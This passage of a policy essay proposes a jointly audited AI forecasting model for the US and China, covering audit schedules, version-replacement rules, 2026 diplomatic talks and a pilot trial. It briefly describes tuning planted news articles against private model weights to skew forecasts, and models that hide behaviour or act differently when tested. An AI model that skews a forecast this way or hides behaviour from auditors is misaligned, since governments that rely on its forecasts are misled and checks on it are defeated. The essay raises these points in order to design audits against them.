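Suppose an audit takes eight months, with one month to repeat the training, one to search for hidden behaviour and six for the first test questions to resolve. If the governments start auditing the newest model each time an audit ends, each approved model will be eight months old when it enters service and sixteen months old when the next one replaces it. Starting an audit every two months would keep models in service no older than ten months, but four audits would always be running at once, which would require four times the staff.

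By the time B finished auditing A's model, it might have one of its own about as good. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after a DeepSeek release in September. Benchmark scores can make models look closer than they are, however.

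The two states could update the approved model with less work by continuing its training on a small batch of new documents and auditing only that batch. If the batch is 1% of a ten-billion-document corpus, they have 100 million documents to scan, and rerunning the extra training takes roughly 1% as much computation as rerunning the whole. However, a few hundred planted documents could still hide in the batch, and B would have to search the finished model again. Adopting a better design also usually means training from scratch. The states might therefore do a full audit every year or two and small updates in between.

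Each State will also judge a new version by its forecasts. If the old version gives the blackout a 4% chance and the new one gives it 15%, A has a reason to refuse to sign the new version. Asking A to decide before it sees the new forecast would not work, because A can run its own copy in private. The States would need to agree in advance on a rule for replacing versions.

One rule would require proof that the new version is better. If its true Brier score is better by 0.01, and the difference between the two versions' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula for paired questions gives a requirement of about 785 resolved questions. A looser rule would replace the old version once the data ruled out the new one being worse by 0.02 or more. If the two are equally good, about 155 questions would usually be enough. The looser rule suits a fast-moving technology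 better, although it would occasionally let a slightly worse model through.

### Leaks, gaming and shared mistakes

Many officials would first object that joint work gives away secrets. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that safety talks offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can see that it would be giving this information away. American companies have also complained since early 2025 that Chinese developers distil their models, which gives A another reason to limit how much of a secret model's reasoning B may read.

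Building the forecaster on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, removes most of this objection because neither state would reveal its best work. They would still show each other how good they are at auditing. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that nearly all of China's models are open and that the US administration also encourages open models. Some people who want a larger American lead accept safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues for tighter export controls but thinks the two countries could still cooperate on AI safety if the talks leave those controls out.

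Inspection could also teach a State how to manipulate the forecast, and this objection is harder to answer. With its own copy of the weights, A could test thousands of versions of a news article and put the one that lowered the forecast most into the evidence file. Zhang and Stadie's planted articles worked without the weights, but a private copy would make such an attack more precise. The States could audit five models instead of one, close the evidence file, and then pick one of the five at random to give the official forecast. An article tuned to one model would probably work less well on the others, but different models share many errors, so A could look for an article that moved all five. The agreed limit on each State's documents, with the other's right of reply, is a stronger protection.

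A State could also train its staff to word questions so that they produce the answer it wants. Suppose that 200 reasonable wordings of the blackout question give forecasts that average 12%, with a standard deviation of three points. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the lowest will typically be near 4% and the highest near 20%. If A proposes the wording with the lowest forecast and B the one with the highest, the two forecasts average about 12%. But if B proposes an ordinary wording, the average drops to about 8%, below the 10% at which A should sign, so B is worse off for being honest. Neither State should therefore choose the wording. Writers from other countries could draft 200 versions of an agreed definition, and a joint random draw could select 20 for the official run.

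A shared model would also expose both governments to the same mistakes. In the earlier example, two separate forecasters were both seriously wrong about 13% of the time, whereas a single shared one would mislead both governments 20% of the time. A hacker would also need to break into only one system. Each government should therefore keep its own analysts and record their forecast before seeing the shared one. This costs little at first, but a government could stop doing it after a few years if the shared forecasts have usually been good and its finance ministry wants to cut the analysts.

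### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States are the obvious candidates for a shared forecaster, and in 2026 they resumed official talks about AI risks. Their previous meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

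Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that China's announcement gave no details about what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said it would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. On 20 September, officials also discussed AI during trade talks in New York, which Bessent led with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

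Four days later the presidents met at the White House. They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on a regular exchange about AI's risks and benefits. Beijing calls the exchange the China-US AI Dialogue, and Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected it to meet by November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each use their own strengths instead of guarding against each other.

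Much about the channel was still undefined just before the next summit. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". A shared forecaster would need that definition from the start, since nobody can forecast the number of AI incidents until both governments count the same things.

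According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the official commitment closest to what a shared forecaster would need. The new chip rule came six days later, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

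Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. The account does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on the technology. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026).

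Bessent's account went further than either president's. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

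It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange separately from the leaders' meeting. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, still described it as scheduled for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). He argues that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs were likely to take up much of the time.

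### Who could evaluate a model on each side

CAISI, which evaluated DeepSeek's models, is the American body best placed to audit a forecasting system, although Beijing would probably object to an American inspector. China has no single counterpart. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces the rules on generative AI. The international network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024 left China out, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so the two countries' evaluators cannot use it to compare methods.

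UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists the officials who sat with each president at the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. They came from the foreign, finance, trade and planning ministries and the leaders' own offices, and none headed an AI evaluation body. That is normal for a summit, but an AI dialogue with the same membership would have no technical experts on either side, repeating Geneva's problem in a new form.

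### What officials and experts have endorsed

People have endorsed several parts of a shared forecaster, but neither these official statements nor the expert proposals that follow include one.

Exchanging evaluation methods has the widest support. Bessent and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy both back it. Xiao also supports shared terminology, channels for reporting incidents, and "joint or parallel" exercises in which the two countries work through scenarios involving AI risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favors exchanging incident reports and methods for evaluating and attacking models. She insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her condition would rule out a forecaster that an American company builds and Chinese experts only inspect. Trump's position would be an obstacle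 to a forecaster under an international authority, since he says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a state media commentary, comes closest to proposing a shared forecast. It urges China and the US to improve systems for assessing AI risks and to use the dialogue for *lianhe yanpan*, or joint assessment. The phrase could mean only discussing risks together, and the commentary does not mention using an AI system for the assessment.

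American experts mostly want to start with smaller steps. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a standing exchange between technical experts, without trading concessions. They take up the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which each country adopts safeguards it finds useful, whatever the other does. Sheehan said at a Brookings Institution event in October that the two sides could compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Anyone checking a forecasting system for hidden behaviour would also need those methods.

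At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about incidents and could draw on public sources. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. A shared forecaster would be meant to narrow these gaps. It could not supply the missing data, but it could give both sides a list of events to count.

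Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body for that kind of work. It would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the military maritime talks, which resumed after being suspended. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes a new round held in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Forecasters could use the definitions as resolution criteria and the incident reviews to settle what had caused a blackout.

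### A version that could start now

The smallest useful trial needs no treaty, sealed room or secret data. Two research institutes, one in each country, could run it with their governments' approval. Chan thinks that a "green light from the top" matters in China even for a limited official dialogue, so an unapproved trial might achieve little there. The steps could be:

1. The institutes choose three models whose weights are public, one American, one Chinese and one from elsewhere, such as Apertus, and record their hashes.
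2. Each writes 100 questions about events that will resolve within three months. Many should concern AI agents, cyberattacks and power cuts, and all should rely on public sources.
3. They compile one evidence file from both countries' press and official publications.
4. Each runs all three models on its own machines, and its experts answer the same questions separately.
5. Both publish hashes of their forecasts, then reveal the forecasts together and wait for the outcomes.

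At the computing cost per forecast assumed earlier, 200 questions would cost about $4,000 per model, or $12,000 for each institute. Staff would cost far more. Each side would share only what the other could download, so the leading State's reluctance to share its weights would not be an obstacle.

The trial would test whether machines in both countries can produce identical forecasts, and whether the Chinese and American models differ on questions about AI accidents. It would also show how many of the 200 questions the two institutes could agree on how to word. Neither side would have much reason to cheat, because little would depend on the results, so the absence of tampering in the trial would be weak evidence about tampering in real talks.

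The institutes could add one parallel exercise of the kind Xiao suggests. Each would work separately through the same scenario, in which an AI agent enters a grid operator's control system, and estimate the chance of each step towards a long blackout. They would then compare estimates, as A and B did when they found that they disagreed mostly about repair times. In a later round, each institute could hide a behaviour in a small model for the other to find.

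Repeating the trial every quarter would produce 800 scored questions in a year. Under the earlier assumptions, about that many are needed to show that one model's Brier score is 0.01 better than another's.
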